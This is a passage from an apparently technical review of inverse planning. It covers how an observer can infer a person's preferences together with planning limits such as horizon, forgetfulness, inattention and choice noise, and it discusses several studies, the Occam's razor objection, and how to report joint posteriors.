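Two recent models infer limits other than a horizon, and both would be good alternatives to test in a refit. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models an agent with a poor memory in a T-shaped maze. The agent has to look into a room at the bottom, remember the object there, and walk to the arm of the T that contains the same object. At every step, each of its memories of the object disappears with probability θ, and the agent takes this into account when it plans. With θ = 0 it looks once and leaves, with θ = 0.4 it stays for extra looks, with θ = 0.7 it goes back to check, and with θ = 1 it skips the room and guesses.

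The observer sees what the agent sees and does, but not what it remembers. For each possible θ, the inference method follows many possible versions of the agent's memory and weights each by how well it predicts the agent's actions. In tests covering 11 values of θ, the average error had fallen by 90% by step 45 and was 0.009 after 100 steps. In one run, θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6 were hard to tell apart at first.

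An observer who considered only horizons could easily mistake the agent that skips the room for a short-sighted one, because looking into the room helps only later. A helper that made this mistake might remind the agent to think ahead, which would not help a forgetful agent. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that mostly left agents with good memories alone, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and told the most forgetful ones directly where to go.

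*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers which objects a driver tends to overlook. Before setting off, the simulated driver chooses which objects to attend to, weighing how well she would drive against how many objects she has to keep in mind. Her habits of noticing or ignoring ice, traffic cones and parked cars also affect the choice. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers making 125 trips each, and recovered the habits well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of habit, so their behaviour gives little evidence of the habit.

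Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain, without using attention, why a driver ignored ice. They fitted a standard model by adjusting its noise, its discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice between cones. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than the real driver and sometimes missed the goal. It also largely avoided one of the two icy patches, while she crossed both about equally often. Discounting and a reward for ice together couldn't reproduce inattention, although the researchers had picked the scenario to make this point. In a second test, on ten real traffic scenes, they recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each.

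Both studies assume that the observer knows the utilities, and both test the method only on agents whose behavior its model describes correctly. Inferring memory or attention together with utilities and a horizon would be considerably harder. An observer can start with tasks in which he knows what the person wants and test whether forgetting or inattention predicts her choices better than a short horizon does.

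### The Occam's razor objection

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour can reveal what someone wants unless the observer assumes something about how she plans. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. For every behaviour and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner may produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is. The diner's ten orders are therefore compatible with her hating the dish. Whatever a helper does for her, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that action at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

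The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest available:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces what she did regardless.
- Everything she did gave her a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and she always takes the highest immediate reward.
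- Everything she did gave her a reward of −1 and everything else 0, and she always takes the lowest immediate reward.

Any description of a planner and a reward also specifies the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A little extra code turns the behaviour into one of these explanations, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation of all. A realistic account of her tastes and mistakes is probably longer, because it has to specify when she errs and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and leave it as a conjecture.

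A fourth explanation, which is harder to dismiss as a trick, reverses everything the diner wants in the sensible account and makes her perfectly bad at getting it. It adds almost nothing to the program and predicts the same actions as the sensible account in every task, so watching her in a new restaurant wouldn't rule it out. Comparing several people who share a goal doesn't help either, because the observer can apply the same reversal to all of them.

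The second absurd explanation is a planning horizon of one step (C = 1). If utilities can depend freely on the actions themselves, this horizon fits any behaviour perfectly, so the observer can never establish a longer one. The earlier examples could distinguish horizons only because they attached utility to outcomes, such as chocolate or champagne, and kept that utility the same when the task changed.

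Bayesian inverse planning avoids the absurd explanations by excluding them from the set it considers. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as reasonable, which observation alone can't establish. But the observer can state his assumption openly. He might assume that she values outcomes rather than actions, that she usually picks the better of the options she has considered, and that she plans in the same way in similar tasks. He can also test part of this by paying her for points in a game. He can be fairly sure what she wants there, and if she were perfectly bad at getting it, she would lose money.

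This reply only partly answers the objection. The game works as a test only if she wants the money, so the observer is still assuming something about what she wants, though few people would dispute that assumption. She may also plan differently at dinner than in the game. And behaviour can't show whether thinking only about tonight is a mistake or just how she likes to live, so two observers could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether to help her explore.

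Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions.

### An attempt to learn the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning, then worked backwards through it to infer the rewards. To avoid the objection, they assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. One version was also given the rewards in some tasks, and another started from a network trained to plan optimally.

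They tested both on simulated agents in small grids. Each agent was optimal, myopic, a hyperbolic discounter, or mistaken about probabilities, with or without noise. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards, as a fraction of the maximum.

| Simulated agent | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisy but rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting near optimal |
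|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Myopic | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% |
| Myopic and noisy | 78% | 91% | 96% | 92% |

Learning the planner helped on average, but not for the myopic agent without noise. For an optimal agent, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the result from about 87% to 98%. That gap came from the limits of 2019 networks, so it is mainly of historical interest.

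A model can pass the held-out check even when its inferred utilities are useless for helping anyone. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards together without starting near optimal, the inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. Yet this version correctly predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions in new grids, compared with 60% to 64% for the other versions that used a network. The exact planner, whose rewards were nearly perfect, predicted only 26%.

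### Whether it is safer to assume a short horizon

An observer may have to guess the noise parameter α, which describes how reliably someone chooses. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that overestimating this reliability did much more harm than underestimating it.

Suppose she prefers 8 to 5 but takes the 5 by mistake. Under her true utilities, this choice has a probability of 5% if α = 1, but only about 0.01% if the observer assumes α = 3, so he nearly rules out her true utilities after one mistake. If she never makes a mistake, her true utilities remain among the best-fitting ones however low he sets α. Setting α too low mostly leaves him less certain than he could be.

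Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating α from tasks with known rewards. In their simulations, four such tasks with five pieces of feedback each were enough to improve the inferred rewards, even when the agents were myopic rather than noisy. The method failed for agents with a discount factor of 0.1, because every candidate reward explained their behaviour about equally well. A study with seven people also supported estimating α, but it was too small to provide strong evidence.

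The same asymmetry seems to hold for the horizon only in some cases. A short horizon is the safer guess when someone takes a near reward, because assuming too short a horizon then only leaves the observer with his prior, as in the earlier example.

When she goes for the distant reward, assuming too short a horizon seriously misleads the observer about her preferences. Suppose she plans through the whole corridor and goes right 95% of the time. If the observer assumes a cutoff of five steps, the 8 can't explain why she goes right, so he can fit her choices only by giving the near reward a value of −3. He then concludes that she dislikes the near reward, which she actually likes. Lowering α moves every prediction towards chance, but shortening C can reverse which option the model predicts. It is therefore safer to use a spread of possible horizons than a short one. This is an inference from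 small examples, since Ghosal and colleagues did not test cutoffs.

### What to report

The most useful single result is a plot of the joint posterior, with the horizon on one axis and the utility on the other, because separate plots would hide how the possible values of one depend on the other. For the chocolate game after one refusal, the joint plot would show a wedge in which any value from 6 upwards is possible at C = 1, but only values of 17 and above are possible at C = 10.

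Beside the plot, the observer should give the utility interval with the horizon fixed and with it unknown, under at least two priors. For the same refusal:

| Horizon | Mean value of chocolate | 90% interval | Probability that C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 19.75 | 17 to 25 | 0 |
| Unknown, with the prior from *Modeling Agents* | 15.0 | 7 to 25 | 0.54 |
| Unknown, with half the prior on full planning | 17.7 | 10 to 25 | 0.14 |

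The table also shows roughly how much the prior contributes. With the prior from *Modeling Agents*, her choice raised the mean by 4.8, from 10.2 to 15.0. Switching to the other prior over the horizon raises it by another 2.7, more than half as much as her choice did. The probability of a short horizon depends even more on the prior, so the observer should also report that the refusal favours C = 1 over C = 10 by a factor of 3.6. Readers can then apply this factor to their own prior over the horizon.

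The report should end with the decisions that depend on its results. If every plausible horizon and prior leads to the same decision, one sentence saying so is enough. If they don't, as with the advice to try the unknown option, the observer should state which planning horizons and how strong a liking for chocolate would make each decision right, so that whoever has to choose knows what to find out first.
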